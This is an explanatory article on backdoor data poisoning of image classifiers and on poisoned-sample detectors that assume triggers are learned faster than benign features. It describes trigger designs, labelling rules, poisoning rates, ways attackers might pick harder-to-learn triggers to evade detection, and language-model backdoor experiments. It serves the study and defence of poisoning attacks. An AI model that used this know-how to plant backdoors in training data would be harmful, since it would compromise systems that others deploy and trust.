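# Are backdoor triggers easier to learn than benign features? The assumption behind poisoned-sample detectors and the attacks that break it

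## Backdoor poisoning, its three labelling rules, and the assumption

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. It learns to do this from a training set of labelled pictures, so anyone who can add pictures to that set has some influence over the network's behaviour. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker adds a small mark or distortion, called the trigger, to some of the training images and changes their labels. The trained network classifies ordinary pictures well and misclassifies pictures only when the trigger appears.

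*Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier of dogs and parrots. The attacker puts a yellow sticker on a few training images and labels them all "parrot". After training, the model classifies a dog with a yellow sticker as a parrot. The attack requires only that the network be flexible enough to learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor, which modern deep networks usually are.

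### Who controls what

The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020), by Li, Jiang and colleagues, distinguishes attackers by whether they supply the victim with a dataset, a training service or a finished model. Poisoned-sample detection mostly concerns the dataset case. Here the attacker can change images and labels but cannot alter the network's design, the training procedure or the deployed system. The defender controls all of those and has the dataset, but does not know which samples carry a trigger, what the trigger looks like, or what rule the attacker used to relabel them. The defender aims to find the poisoned samples and remove them before training the model that will be deployed. Many detectors first train a disposable network on the suspect data and examine how it responds to each image.

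Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* that an attacker can backdoor a model by supplying data alone, without knowing the model or the rest of its training data. Against a face recognition system with around 600,000 training samples, about 50 poisoned samples, which one insider on a data-collection team could supply, were enough to make the system accept triggered faces as the target person more than 90% of the time.

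A cat labelled "airplane" is an obvious mistake to anyone who sees it, but few people will check tens of thousands of labels by eye. Li and colleagues also describe clean-label attacks, in which the attacker poisons only images that already belong to the target class, so there is no wrong label to find.

### One image under three rules

CIFAR-10 is a standard research dataset of small colour photographs, 32 pixels by 32, in ten classes numbered from 0 (airplane) to 9 (truck). Its training set has 50,000 images. A white square of 3×3 pixels painted on a photograph of a cat (class 3) covers nine of its 1,024 pixels. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, use this square as the trigger on 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. That percentage is the poisoning rate.

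The attacker must also choose a label for the marked cat. We write y for an image's true class, K for the number of classes (here ten) and y_t for a target label that the attacker picks once (here airplane).

| Attack | New label | Marked cat (3) | Marked truck (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | y_t | airplane (0) | airplane (0) |
| All-to-all | (y + 1) mod K | deer (4) | airplane (0) |
| Untargeted | a uniform draw from the K labels | any of the ten | any of the ten |

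In the all-to-one attack, every marked image is labelled airplane, whatever its original class. The all-to-all attack gives each marked image the label of the next class, and "mod K" means that the count returns to zero after the last class, so a truck becomes an airplane. In the untargeted attack, the attacker picks one of the ten labels uniformly at random for each marked image. Two marked cats can therefore be labelled frog and ship, and about one marked image in ten keeps its correct label.

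All three rules go back to *BadNets* (2017), by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, which Li and colleagues credit with the first backdoor attack in deep learning. Its first experiments used MNIST's handwritten digits and a trigger of one or a few bright pixels in the bottom right corner, where the original images are always dark. In the "single target" attack, the attacker labelled images of digit i with the trigger as j, and *BadNets* tested all 90 pairs of different digits. The network's error on these marked images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%. In the "all-to-all" attack, the attacker labelled each marked digit i as i + 1, and the error averaged 0.56%. Accuracy on unmarked digits changed little in either attack.

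A second experiment used the random variant on photographs of US traffic signs in three classes. Signs marked with a yellow square received a randomly chosen incorrect label. The poisoned network then classified only 1.3% of marked signs correctly, compared with 82% for a clean network.

The single-target attack on MNIST in *BadNets* took its marked images from one source digit at a time, whereas today's all-to-one attacks draw them from every class. *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2020) found that, with equal numbers of poisoned samples, drawing from many classes worked significantly better. The attacker in *BadNets* also had much more power, because the victim had outsourced the whole training job. In some of the digit attacks, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size to bring the training error down. Someone who only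 supplies data can't do this, so the near-perfect all-to-all result on digits may overstate how well the attack would work for them.

### Measuring the attack and the defence

Two numbers describe how well an attack works. Benign accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly, which the attacker wants to keep high to avoid suspicion. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that the model classifies as the attacker wants. For an all-to-one attack, the desired class is "airplane", and for an all-to-all attack, it is the class after the correct one. An untargeted attack has no target class, and Gu and colleagues count any misclassification as a success.

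A detector is judged by its true positive rate, the share of poisoned samples it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of benign samples it flags. The first must be very high because a handful of poisoned samples can be enough to plant a backdoor, and the second must be very low because benign samples vastly outnumber poisoned ones. Suppose a detector with a true positive rate of 96% and a false positive rate of 5% screens the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images above. It removes 2,400 of the 2,500 poisoned images, along with 2,375 benign ones. The remaining 100 poisoned images make up about 0.2% of what is left. Wang and colleagues found that an all-to-one attack at that poisoning rate still succeeds 87.8% of the time, so a working backdoor could survive this detector.

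### The assumption

The loss is a number that measures how badly a network's answer fits an image's label. It is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the label in the dataset. This is zero if the network is certain of that label and about 2.3 if it gives ten classes equal probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's internal numbers, and one full pass through the training set is an epoch. A hidden layer is a stage of computation between the pixels and the final answer. Its outputs, called activations, can serve as coordinates that place each image in a many-dimensional space. A shortcut feature is a property that happens to predict the labels in a training set without being what the labels are about, like the grass behind the cows in farm photographs.

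A white square that always appears with the label "airplane" is a shortcut feature planted on purpose. Real airplanes vary in shape, angle and background, while the square looks the same every time, so it is natural to expect a network to learn the square more easily. If so, a defender who knows nothing about the trigger can look for training images that the network learns suspiciously easily.

Hou, Luo and colleagues (2024) made this expectation explicit in *FLARE*, which also proposes a detector. They argue that advanced methods for cleaning datasets share a hidden assumption that the connections between triggers and target labels are "simpler to learn than the benign features". Benign features are whatever in an unmodified image predicts its true class. They also argue that the assumption can fail.

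Whether a trigger is easier to learn than benign features depends on both the trigger and the features. Benign features are easier to learn in handwritten digits than in photographs, where cats and dogs share most of their outline. A result for a white-square trigger on one dataset may therefore not hold for the same trigger on another.

### Four meanings of "easier"

Detectors cannot directly measure whether a trigger is "simpler to learn", so their designers have used at least four different measurable proxies.

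One is speed. If the link from trigger to label is easy to learn, the network should learn it in fewer epochs, and the loss on poisoned samples should fall while the loss on benign samples is still high. Anti-backdoor learning, a 2021 defence, relies on this. Another is how much of the image the prediction depends on. Nine white pixels may be enough for the network to label a marked cat "airplane", while recognising an unmarked cat takes ears, fur and posture spread over much of the picture.

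Other detectors test how well the prediction survives perturbation. The defender alters the image, for instance by multiplying all its pixel values, and checks whether the predicted label changes. A strong trigger should keep forcing its label even when the rest of the picture has become unrecognisable. SCALE-UP, a detector from 2023, works this way. The fourth reading concerns geometry. If the network uses different features to classify real airplanes and marked images as "airplane", the two groups may have distinct activations in the last hidden layer. Activation clustering uses a clustering algorithm to separate them.

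The four measures track different things. Only the first is about learning in the strict sense, because it follows the network through training. The other three examine a network at a single moment, often after training. A trigger can be small and still fragile, because a prediction that rests on nine pixels fails as soon as something covers them. Poisoned samples may also fail to form a separate cluster. The last hidden layer feeds straight into the final answer, so training pushes everything labelled "airplane" towards activations that produce that answer. A network might learn the trigger in the first epoch and still mix marked cats with real airplanes in that layer.

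The trigger's design can also make one reading of the assumption hold while another fails, even in all-to-one attacks, where the assumption should be safest. Chen and colleagues' Blend attack mixes a faint pattern into the picture instead of stamping a patch onto it. A model may learn the pattern quickly because it is the same in every poisoned image, but if the pattern is spread across the picture, the prediction need not depend on only a few pixels.

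WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, could produce a different mismatch. Its attacker also plants cover samples, training images that carry a similar but not identical warp and keep their correct labels. Training on them penalises the network for reacting to distortion in general. The network has to respond to one particular warp, and a response that narrow may well not survive when a defender changes the pixels. So one detector's success or failure against one attack is evidence about the reading of the assumption that the detector uses, and neither establishes nor refutes the assumption in general.

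### Detecting the trigger and learning the rule

The word "learn" is also ambiguous. A network can learn to detect the white square, and it can also learn the whole rule that links the square to the label. The difference hardly matters in an all-to-one attack, because a network that detects the square only has to assign one fixed label. Outside all-to-one attacks, most of the assumption's failures depend on this difference.

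In an all-to-all attack, noticing the trigger is not enough to predict the label. The square on the cat indicates that the label will be wrong, but to answer "deer" the network must also recognise the cat, which requires the benign features. The square itself may still be very easy to see. Wang and colleagues similarly split such attacks into recognising the group of classes that an image comes from and sending it to the target for that group. They consider the all-to-one task simpler than ordinary classification, and say that this advantage shrinks as the number of target labels grows. An untargeted attack gives the network even less information, because no rule links the square to a particular label.

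*BadNets* already described this division. Gu and colleagues imagined building the all-to-all attack from three networks: one that classifies digits normally, a copy of it with the labels shifted by one, and a third that detects the trigger and selects which of the other two outputs to use. The attacker cannot install this design because the victim fixes the architecture, so the question was whether an ordinary network could learn to imitate it.

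In the network with the all-to-all backdoor, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters (small pattern detectors that slide across the image) that seemed to serve only to recognise the trigger. The traffic-sign networks had no such filters in their first layer. But in the traffic-sign network with random labels, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger, a yellow square, was present. That network had learned to detect the square even though it predicted no particular label.

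These observations of trained networks show that a distinct trigger detector can exist under all-to-all and random labels. They don't show how early in training it appeared or whether the network learned the rest of the labelling rule at the same time. That timing matters for poisoned-sample detectors that use the loss. Even if the network detects the square early, its loss on a marked cat will not get near zero until it can also tell that the label should be "deer".

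## Why a trigger with a single target label is easy to learn

In an all-to-one attack, the network can give a marked image the attacker's label without recognising what the image shows. A small model of how classifiers score labels helps to explain why this makes the attack easy to learn. A classifier computes a score for each label, then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Suppose that an image of class c gives label j the score

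a(j, c) + b(j)·t

where t is 1 if the image carries the trigger and 0 if it doesn't. The numbers a(j, c) stand for what the network has learned from benign features, and b(j) is what the trigger adds to the score of label j.

Let a(j, c) be 5 when j is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and let b be 10 for "airplane" and 0 for every other label. An unmarked cat then scores 5 for "cat" and 0 for the other nine labels, so the network gives "cat" a probability of 94%. With the white square added, the cat scores 10 for "airplane" and still 5 for "cat", and "airplane" gets 99%. A marked truck or frog ends up in the same place. One number, b(airplane), carries out the whole attack, and it has no effect on unmarked images because t is 0 for them. It only has to exceed the 5 points by which the correct class leads. (This works because every marked image has the same label. No choice of a and b produces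 the all-to-all rule.)

Early in training, the correct class has no lead. Suppose the network has learned nothing about the ten classes, so that every a(j, c) is 0. Raising b(airplane) to 5 is then enough to give "airplane" a probability of 94% on every marked image, for a loss of about 0.06. The loss on unmarked images is still 2.3, so the network can fit the poisoned samples before it learns to distinguish the classes.

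The model takes t and c as given, but a real network has to compute both from the pixels. The model therefore shows that the rule is simple for a network that already detects the trigger, but it doesn't show how soon the network learns to detect it.

### Why the poisoned samples pull together

Networks learn by gradient descent. For each adjustable number, or parameter, training computes the gradient, which is how fast the loss changes as the parameter increases, and then moves the parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. In the model above, the gradient for b(airplane) on a marked image is p − 1, where p is the probability the network currently gives to "airplane". At the start p is 0.1, so each of the 2,500 marked images gives a gradient of −0.9 and pushes b(airplane) up by the same amount, whether it shows a cat or a truck.

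Gradients from benign images are much less consistent. For example, the network adds a constant to the "airplane" score of every image. One benign image in ten is an airplane and has a gradient of −0.9 for this constant, while the other nine have gradients of +0.1, so the gradients cancel exactly. To improve on benign images, the network has to find features that separate the classes, and each class needs different ones.

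Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, a benchmark of backdoor attacks and defences, tested whether real gradients behave like this. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 under the Blend attack and recorded the gradients of poisoned and clean samples separately. They then computed the gradient signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared mean of a parameter's gradient across samples divided by its variance. The ratio is high when most samples push the parameter in the same direction. Averaged over all parameters, it was much larger for poisoned samples than for clean ones at every poisoning rate and trigger strength they tried, and the gap was widest in the early epochs. Poisoned samples also had larger gradients.

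Wu and colleagues believe that the updates agree because all poisoned samples have the same target class, while clean samples have many. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) similarly attributes the ease of the backdoor task to the explicit correlation between trigger and target class. This explanation is plausible and fits the arithmetic above, but the gradient measurements all come from one attack with one target label. Testing it properly would require keeping the trigger fixed and varying the labelling rule.

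The size of the gradients probably has a different cause, the mismatch between picture and label. Suppose the network recognises the ten classes with 94% confidence but does not yet use the trigger. A marked cat labelled "airplane" then gives b(airplane) a gradient of −0.99, because the network assigns "airplane" a probability of only about 1%. A marked airplane in a clean-label attack gives only −0.06, because the network already recognises the airplane by its wings. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) uses this reasoning to explain why attacks that change labels need fewer poisoned samples than clean-label attacks, since the model has to rely on the trigger when the picture contradicts its label. Its clean-label attack therefore marks images that are hard to recognise as members of the target class.

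Any wrong label produces this conflict, whether or not the other marked images share that label. The single target label therefore better explains why the gradients agree than how large they are.

Strong and consistent gradients do not guarantee fast learning either. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, CIFAR-10 has only 50 poisoned images, and Wu and colleagues note that the combined update from these images is too weak to dominate training. They also counted how often the network forgot a training sample, meaning that it classified the sample correctly in one epoch and wrongly in the next. The network forgot poisoned samples less often than clean ones only when the poisoning rate and the trigger strength were both high enough. Their loss curves show that the network learns triggers quickly, except for the small BadNets patch.

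Newer evidence covers a wider range of attacks but is less direct. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes a network with two branches, one designed to absorb shortcuts, and tracks the size of the gradients at each branch's output. The ratio between the two started near 1 for all samples. Over the first six epochs, it stayed there for clean samples but rose sharply for poisoned ones under all eight attacks. Some of the steepest rises, to more than 1,000, came from clean-label attacks. This supports the view that triggers give a strong and consistent signal early in training, but the shortcut branch, which an ordinary network lacks, was built to respond to such signals.

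### How strong the trigger has to be

A trigger can also be "easy" in that it needs few poisoned samples or only a faint mark. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, worked out the trade-off between the number of poisoned samples and the strength of the mark for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The model has two classes, each a cloud of points with the same bell-shaped (Gaussian) spread around its own centre. The attacker takes a fraction r of the source class, shifts these points by a distance α in a fixed direction v, and relabels them as the target class. The shift is the trigger and α is its strength. The source class is half of the data, so the poisoning rate is r/2.

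The classifier is a single artificial neuron that computes

f(x) = w·x + (h/2)(u·x)² + d

and chooses a class by the sign of f(x). The first term is an ordinary linear classifier. The second measures how far x lies along a direction u and squares the result, with h setting how much this counts. Seddik and Seddik compare a neuron that cannot adapt its features to the data, which in practice means a purely linear classifier with h = 0, to one whose direction u has adapted to the trigger. A frozen random direction is almost as blind to the trigger as no direction at all. In a space with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image has colour values (3,072), its typical overlap with the trigger is about 2% of the maximum.

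In the linear classifier, the poisoned points tilt the weights w towards the trigger by an amount proportional to r·α. At test time, adding the trigger moves a point by α in that direction, which pushes it towards the target class by an amount proportional to r·α². To keep this push constant as r shrinks, α has to grow as r^(−1/2).

With learned features, the poisoned points also switch on the squared term, and h grows in proportion to r·α². A triggered point has a value of about α along u, which the neuron squares, so the push is proportional to r·α⁴. The required α therefore grows only as r^(−1/4) as r shrinks. With 100 times fewer poisoned samples, an attacker needs a trigger 10 times as strong for the linear classifier (100^(1/2) = 10), but only about 3.2 times as strong for the neuron with learned features (100^(1/4) ≈ 3.2).

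The full formulas also give absolute strengths. Take classes far enough apart for 93% benign accuracy, an attack success rate of 90%, and strengths in units of the spread within a class:

| Poisoned share of the source class | Strength needed, linear classifier | Strength needed, learned features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 25 | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 251 | 19 |

These values come from the limit of small r, so the first row is approximate. Benign accuracy barely changes in either case. When r is very small, the attack success rate can't exceed about 98.5% in this example, however strong the trigger is. Learning features doesn't raise this ceiling, but makes it much easier to approach.

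Seddik and Seddik confirmed both exponents on artificial data and on data modelled on pairs of classes from three image datasets, including ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For the image experiments, they trained the neuron on points drawn from Gaussian distributions with the same means and covariances as the images, so the results are better evidence for the formulas than for how the neuron behaves on real photographs. They also found that a neural network trained to learn features needed a weaker trigger than the same network with frozen features. Fixing u at the trigger direction is also a simplification, because when they trained u along with everything else, its overlap with that direction was between 64% and 95% of the maximum.

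They present the result as an explanation for Souly and colleagues' (2025) finding that the number of poisoned documents needed to backdoor a language model stays nearly constant as the training data grows. The explanation looks incomplete, because with a constant number of poisoned documents, r shrinks as the data grows, and the model requires a stronger trigger when r shrinks, even with learned features.

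The model has only one source class and one target class, which is the main limit on what it can show about the assumption behind poisoned-sample detectors. Its squared term detects the trigger by giving every input far along u the same label. The scaling laws therefore describe the easiest labelling rule. They also describe a fully trained model, so they don't show whether it fitted the trigger before the benign features.

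### When a stronger trigger makes a weaker backdoor

Seddik and Seddik use the same trigger strength in training and at test time, which an attacker may not be able to do. A sticker on a real stop sign has a limited size, while the attacker can make the trigger in the training images as strong as they like. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, mostly for linear models, by fixing the test trigger and varying the training trigger's strength α.

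They found that the attack success rate rises with α up to a point and then falls. For a squared loss, and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, the weight that the trained model places on the trigger is approximately

Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive and do not depend on α. The weight is largest at α = √(B/C). Beyond that, the poisoned samples are so easy to classify that a small weight on the trigger already fits them, and training has little reason to increase it. A small weight is then not enough for the weaker test trigger. If the test trigger has strength α as well, the push is α times this weight, or Aα² / (B + Cα²), which never falls. So the two papers do not conflict on this point.

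Flynn and colleagues saw the same peak in a ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image network, trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with a 2×2-pixel corner trigger and a 5% poisoning rate. Benign accuracy also rose with the strength of the training trigger, because less of the training went to fitting poisoned samples. An attacker who makes the training trigger very easy to learn can therefore end up with a backdoor that a realistic sticker fails to activate.

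The direction of the trigger also matters. Flynn and colleagues show that the most damaging trigger points in the direction in which the data vary least, because little benign signal there competes with it. One example is the dark corner of MNIST images, where *BadNets* placed its bright pixels. In Seddik and Seddik's formula, the required α for a trigger along a principal direction of the data is proportional to the spread of the classes in that direction. This implies that triggers in high-variance directions are harder for the attacker, although Seddik and Seddik describe them as easier.

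### Trigger size, poisoning rate and model complexity

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, examined which properties of the attack and the model make a backdoor easier to learn. They measure ease by how much weight the poisoned samples need in the training loss. The model minimises

(loss on benign samples) + β · (loss on poisoned samples) + λ · (penalty for complexity)

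and β goes from 0, where the poisoned samples do not count, to 1, where they count in full. For each β they train the model to its optimum, then record its loss on triggered test images. Plotting that loss against β gives a backdoor learning curve. A curve that drops steeply near β = 0 belongs to a model that picks up the backdoor as soon as the poisoned samples have any influence. This differs from speed in epochs, since every point on the curve is a fully trained model.

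For simple classifiers on two-class problems, the curves dropped faster with larger triggers (6×6 pixels instead of 3×3 on MNIST, 16×16 instead of 8×8 on CIFAR-10), more visible triggers and higher poisoning rates. They also dropped faster with a smaller penalty λ, which allows the model to be more complex. With a large enough λ, some classifiers remained accurate on benign images while the backdoor mostly failed.

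How easily a model learns a trigger depends partly on its spare capacity. Cinà and colleagues conclude that a model has to become more complex to learn a backdoor unless it is already complex enough. A tightly restricted classifier can learn the benign task without learning the trigger, which appears in only a minority of the samples.

Their results for deep networks come from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of the large photograph collection ImageNet. They fine-tuned ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, which had already learned from other images:

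| Poisoning rate | Epochs | Success, ResNet-18 | Success, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 42% | 72% |
| 5% | 50 | 53% | 81% |
| 15% | 10 | 88% | 94% |
| 15% | 50 | 89% | 95% |

Benign accuracy was at least 95% throughout. Cinà and colleagues summarise each curve by its initial slope, rescaled to between −1 and 1, where values near 1 mean fast learning. For these networks, the slope estimated over the full range of β stayed between 0.90 and 0.94 while the success rate varied from 42% to 95%. The slope is therefore a poor measure of how well a backdoor works in a deep network.

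The attacks in these experiments also had more than one target label, because they relabelled class i as i + 1. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, each trigger still led to one label, because Cinà and colleagues gave each class its own trigger. They did this because a linear model cannot link one trigger to two different labels. The harder labelling rule may partly explain the low success rates on Imagenette at a 5% poisoning rate. The experiments are better evidence about trigger size, poisoning rate and model complexity than about how easy an all-to-one attack is.

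### The trigger as the strongest feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell triggers from benign features without assumptions about the data or the attack. The comparison so far has taken for granted that someone can. They pasted hats onto some of ImageNet's cat pictures without changing the labels. The trained model was then more likely to predict "cat" when they added a hat to a picture of something else. The hat works as a trigger even though a cat in a hat is a plausible picture with a correct label.

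In another demonstration, Khaddaj and colleagues left the training set unchanged. ImageNet has a "tennis ball" class, and adding a tennis ball to an unrelated picture can make an ordinary model predict that class. The ball behaves like a backdoor trigger, though nobody planted it. Any general method for detecting triggers would have to treat the hat and the tennis ball differently from other features, and the images alone provide no basis for that. They conclude that every defence relies on some assumption, stated or not.

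The one they choose is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an image, such as "has cat ears" or "has a red square". For a feature φ, let g(k) be the model's average output on images that have the feature but were absent from training, when exactly k training images have it. The output here is a margin, which is high when the model favours the label that the dataset gives the image. The strength of the feature at k is

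s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example helps. If m training images carry the trigger, the assumption requires that, for some fraction q between 0 and 1 and some gap δ > 0,

s_trigger(qm) ≥ s_φ(qm) + δ

for every other feature φ that also occurs in exactly m training images.

This is narrower than the claim that triggers are easier to learn than benign features. It compares the trigger only with equally common features, so it does not compare cat ears in 5,000 images with a red square in 500. It also counts examples instead of epochs. But it still depends on the labels. Training on one more marked image labelled "airplane" helps the model classify the next marked image because that image is also labelled "airplane".

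Khaddaj and colleagues link the assumption to the attack's success. Before poisoning, the model should do badly on the attacker's labels, so g(0) is low. If the attack works, g(m) is high, so the output must rise quickly somewhere between 0 and m. If some other feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's trigger instead.

To turn this into a detector, they approximate the model's output on each image by adding up weights, one for every image in the training set, that express how much each training image raises or lowers the output. Let n be the number of training images and ε the mean squared error of the approximation. They prove that if

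δ > 2mC·ε^(1/2)·n^(1/4)

for a constant C, then one particular set of m images maximises a score that compares how much the images in the set support one another with how much the other images support them. That set consists of exactly the poisoned samples.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice because the defender must know m, and finding the best set is computationally intractable in general. Khaddaj and colleagues instead guess several sizes and use a local search, which the proof does not cover. To estimate the weights, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each of eight attacks.

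The assumption can be tested by estimating how strongly the true trigger feature affects each training image and checking whether this separates poisoned images from clean ones. Separation is measured by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image scores higher than a random clean one, for which 50% is chance. In a test of eight attacks, the AUROC was at least 97% for seven and 60.9% for the other, which had a poisoning rate of 5%. The estimates for that attack used random halves of the training set, which contained about half of the poisoned images, and these were already more than enough for the model to learn the backdoor. Adding another poisoned image changed nothing, so the trigger's strength at that point was essentially zero.

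With subsets of 30%, the backdoor was no longer saturated and the AUROC rose to 99.3%. The attack's success implies a steep rise somewhere between 0 and m, but the detector needs that rise to occur at the subset size the defender chose. If an attack is too easy to learn, it can already be saturated at that size, and the detector can miss it.

The local search did worse than the check with the true trigger, with AUROCs between 74% and 96%, but it was still useful. After Khaddaj and colleagues removed the highest-scoring images and retrained, the models classified at least 83% of triggered images correctly under every attack, while benign accuracy fell by roughly 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

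### Can an attacker choose a trigger that is hard to learn?

If detectors look for triggers that are easy to learn, an attacker has a reason to choose a difficult one. The extreme case would be a cryptographic trigger, where the attacker marks images with a secret key and nobody without the key can tell which images were marked. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that data poisoning cannot install such a trigger, because the network has to learn it from examples too.

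Let V be the rule that decides whether an input carries the trigger. The attacker supplies training inputs whose labels depend on V, and V affects training only through those labels. If the trained model then gives the attacker's response on new triggered inputs and behaves normally on others, anyone can compute V for an input by checking whether the model gives that response. The training procedure has therefore learned V from labelled examples. This means the attacker cannot install a rule that no efficient procedure can learn. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used could also recover the rule by running the same training procedure.

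Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023 as inputs. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, a sequence was a trigger if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024.

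After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the models separated new triggers from non-triggers with 86% to 94% accuracy in the easy version. In the hard version they scored 50% or 51%, which is chance. Yet they scored 82% to 87% on the hard examples they had trained on, so they had memorised much of the poisoned data without learning a rule that worked on new examples. Such samples would look like ordinary wrong labels to a detector and would be useless to the attacker.

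So there is a limit on how hard a trigger can be to learn, but it is a loose one. A rule is "learnable" here if some efficient procedure can learn it from a feasible number of examples, and recognising cats and trucks is learnable in this sense too. In another experiment, Kaneko used a trigger made of up to ten text strings that all had to be present, and installing the backdoor took more examples as the number of strings grew. An attacker can therefore make a trigger gradually harder to learn. The theorem does not rule out a trigger that is as hard to learn as the benign features, or harder, provided the attacker can supply enough poisoned samples.

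The proof also has conditions that matter for dataset screening. It covers attacks that change labels, but not those in which the attacker uses a secret to tailor the training inputs so that they differ from the test inputs. The defender's half of the result assumes a representative set of inputs already labelled as triggered or not. Kaneko treats obtaining this set as a separate problem, but someone screening a poisoned dataset is still trying to find out which inputs are triggered.

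## Detectors that rely on poisoned samples being learned first

Anti-backdoor learning treats training on a poisoned dataset as two tasks that run at the same time. The network minimises

(average loss on benign samples) + (average loss on poisoned samples)

and if the backdoor is the easier task, the second term should fall first. The defender can't compute the two terms separately, but can record the loss of every individual image and look for those whose loss fell unusually early.

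### The loss curves from 2021

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* trained a WideResNet-16-1, a small 16-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 under nine attacks. Each attack had one target label and a 10% poisoning rate. Under all nine, the average loss on poisoned samples fell faster than the loss on benign samples in the first few epochs. Under six of them, the average loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two epochs.

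The three slower attacks were SIG, FC and LBA. SIG is a clean-label attack that adds a faint wave pattern to the whole image. FC (feature collision) and LBA (latent backdoor attack) are feature-space attacks, in which the attacker designs the trigger around a network's internal activations instead of choosing a fixed pixel pattern.

The paper argues that attackers can't avoid this weakness. A trigger that is hard to learn would make the attack fail or require many more poisoned samples, so the strongest attacks should also be the fastest to learn. The loss curves only partly support this. FC, SIG and LBA were all learned slowly, and FC had the lowest attack success rate, 89%, but SIG and LBA succeeded more than 99% of the time. Speed also depends on the number of poisoned samples. With the same BadNets trigger, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster at a poisoning rate of 10% than at 5%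 or 1%.

Loss curves are harder to interpret for clean-label attacks. The network can reach a low loss on a marked airplane labelled "airplane" by using either the trigger or the airplane's own features. A fast drop in the loss is therefore weaker evidence that the network has learned the trigger than it would be for a marked cat labelled "airplane".

### Why early filtering is not enough

*Anti-Backdoor Learning* rejects the obvious detector, which would train for about five epochs and delete the images with the lowest loss. The loss curves show averages, and some poisoned samples still have a high loss when the average is near zero. Deletion would miss these samples, and some attacks can succeed with only 50 or 100 poisoned samples. These include Trojan, whose trigger is optimised to activate particular neurons, and Dynamic, whose trigger varies from image to image.

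Training for longer before measuring the loss would give the model time to learn the slower poisoned samples, but it would also learn more benign ones. After 20 epochs of ordinary training under the BadNets attack, only 26% of the 500 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest loss were poisoned. A random selection would have contained 10%, so low loss helped identify poisoned images, but not well enough for a usable detector. The share was 21% on a 12-class subset of ImageNet and 89% on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

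The defender also has to let the network learn the backdoor in order to see which samples it learns early. The defender must then either repair that network or train a new one on a cleaner dataset.

### Holding the loss at a threshold

Anti-backdoor learning keeps the gap open by stopping benign samples from reaching a very low loss. For the first 20 epochs, it minimises the average over all samples of

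sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ

where ℓ is the loss on one sample, γ is a threshold, and the sign is +1 above the threshold and −1 below it. With γ = 0.5, a sample with a loss of 0.8 contributes 0.8, and training lowers its loss as usual. A sample with a loss of 0.3 contributes −0.3, so minimising the total means raising its loss. Samples should therefore hover around 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 61% for the label in the dataset. The paper calls this local gradient ascent, because training increases the loss only in the region below the threshold.

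The formula also applies to poisoned samples, so it isn't obvious why their loss doesn't hover at 0.5 too. The paper's explanation is that their loss falls so fast that it escapes the threshold, but this doesn't really explain why the reversed gradient fails to bring it back up.

The measured effect is much more convincing than the explanation for it. On all three datasets, every image isolated with γ set to 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 was poisoned, but this test covered only BadNets at a 10% poisoning rate. Flooding, an existing technique against overfitting, worked about as well. Its loss, |ℓ − γ| + γ, has the same gradient as the formula above on either side of the threshold, so the similar result is unsurprising.

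### Isolation and unlearning

At the end of epoch 20, the defender isolates the 1% of images with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10 with a 10% poisoning rate, 5,000 of the 50,000 images are poisoned, and the defender isolates 500. Even if all 500 are poisoned, the true positive rate is only 10%.

Deleting the isolated samples and retraining from scratch does not reliably remove the backdoor. When *Anti-Backdoor Learning* did this with the isolated 1% under BadNets, the attack success rate stayed at 100%. Removing 20% of the dataset lowered it to 11%, but this discards 10,000 images, at least half of them benign.

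The defence instead uses the 500 images as examples of what the network should forget. It first trains for another 60 epochs on the full dataset to recover benign accuracy. In the last 20 epochs, it minimises

(average loss on the remaining samples) − (average loss on the isolated samples)

and the minus sign means that training raises the loss on the isolated images. The network then becomes less likely to answer "airplane" when it sees the white square.

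The remaining samples still include 4,500 poisoned images, and training on them strengthens the backdoor. But each loss term is averaged over its own set, so these missed images make up only 9% of the first term, while the isolated images make up all of the second. The poisoned images also share a single target label, so weakening the link from the square to "airplane" on 500 of them weakens it on the other 4,500. The attack success rate of BadNets fell from 100% to 3%.

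The results for the nine attacks in the loss curves were:

| Attack | Loss near zero after two epochs? | Success, no defence | Success after defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | yes | 100% | 3.0% |
| Trojan | yes | 100% | 3.8% |
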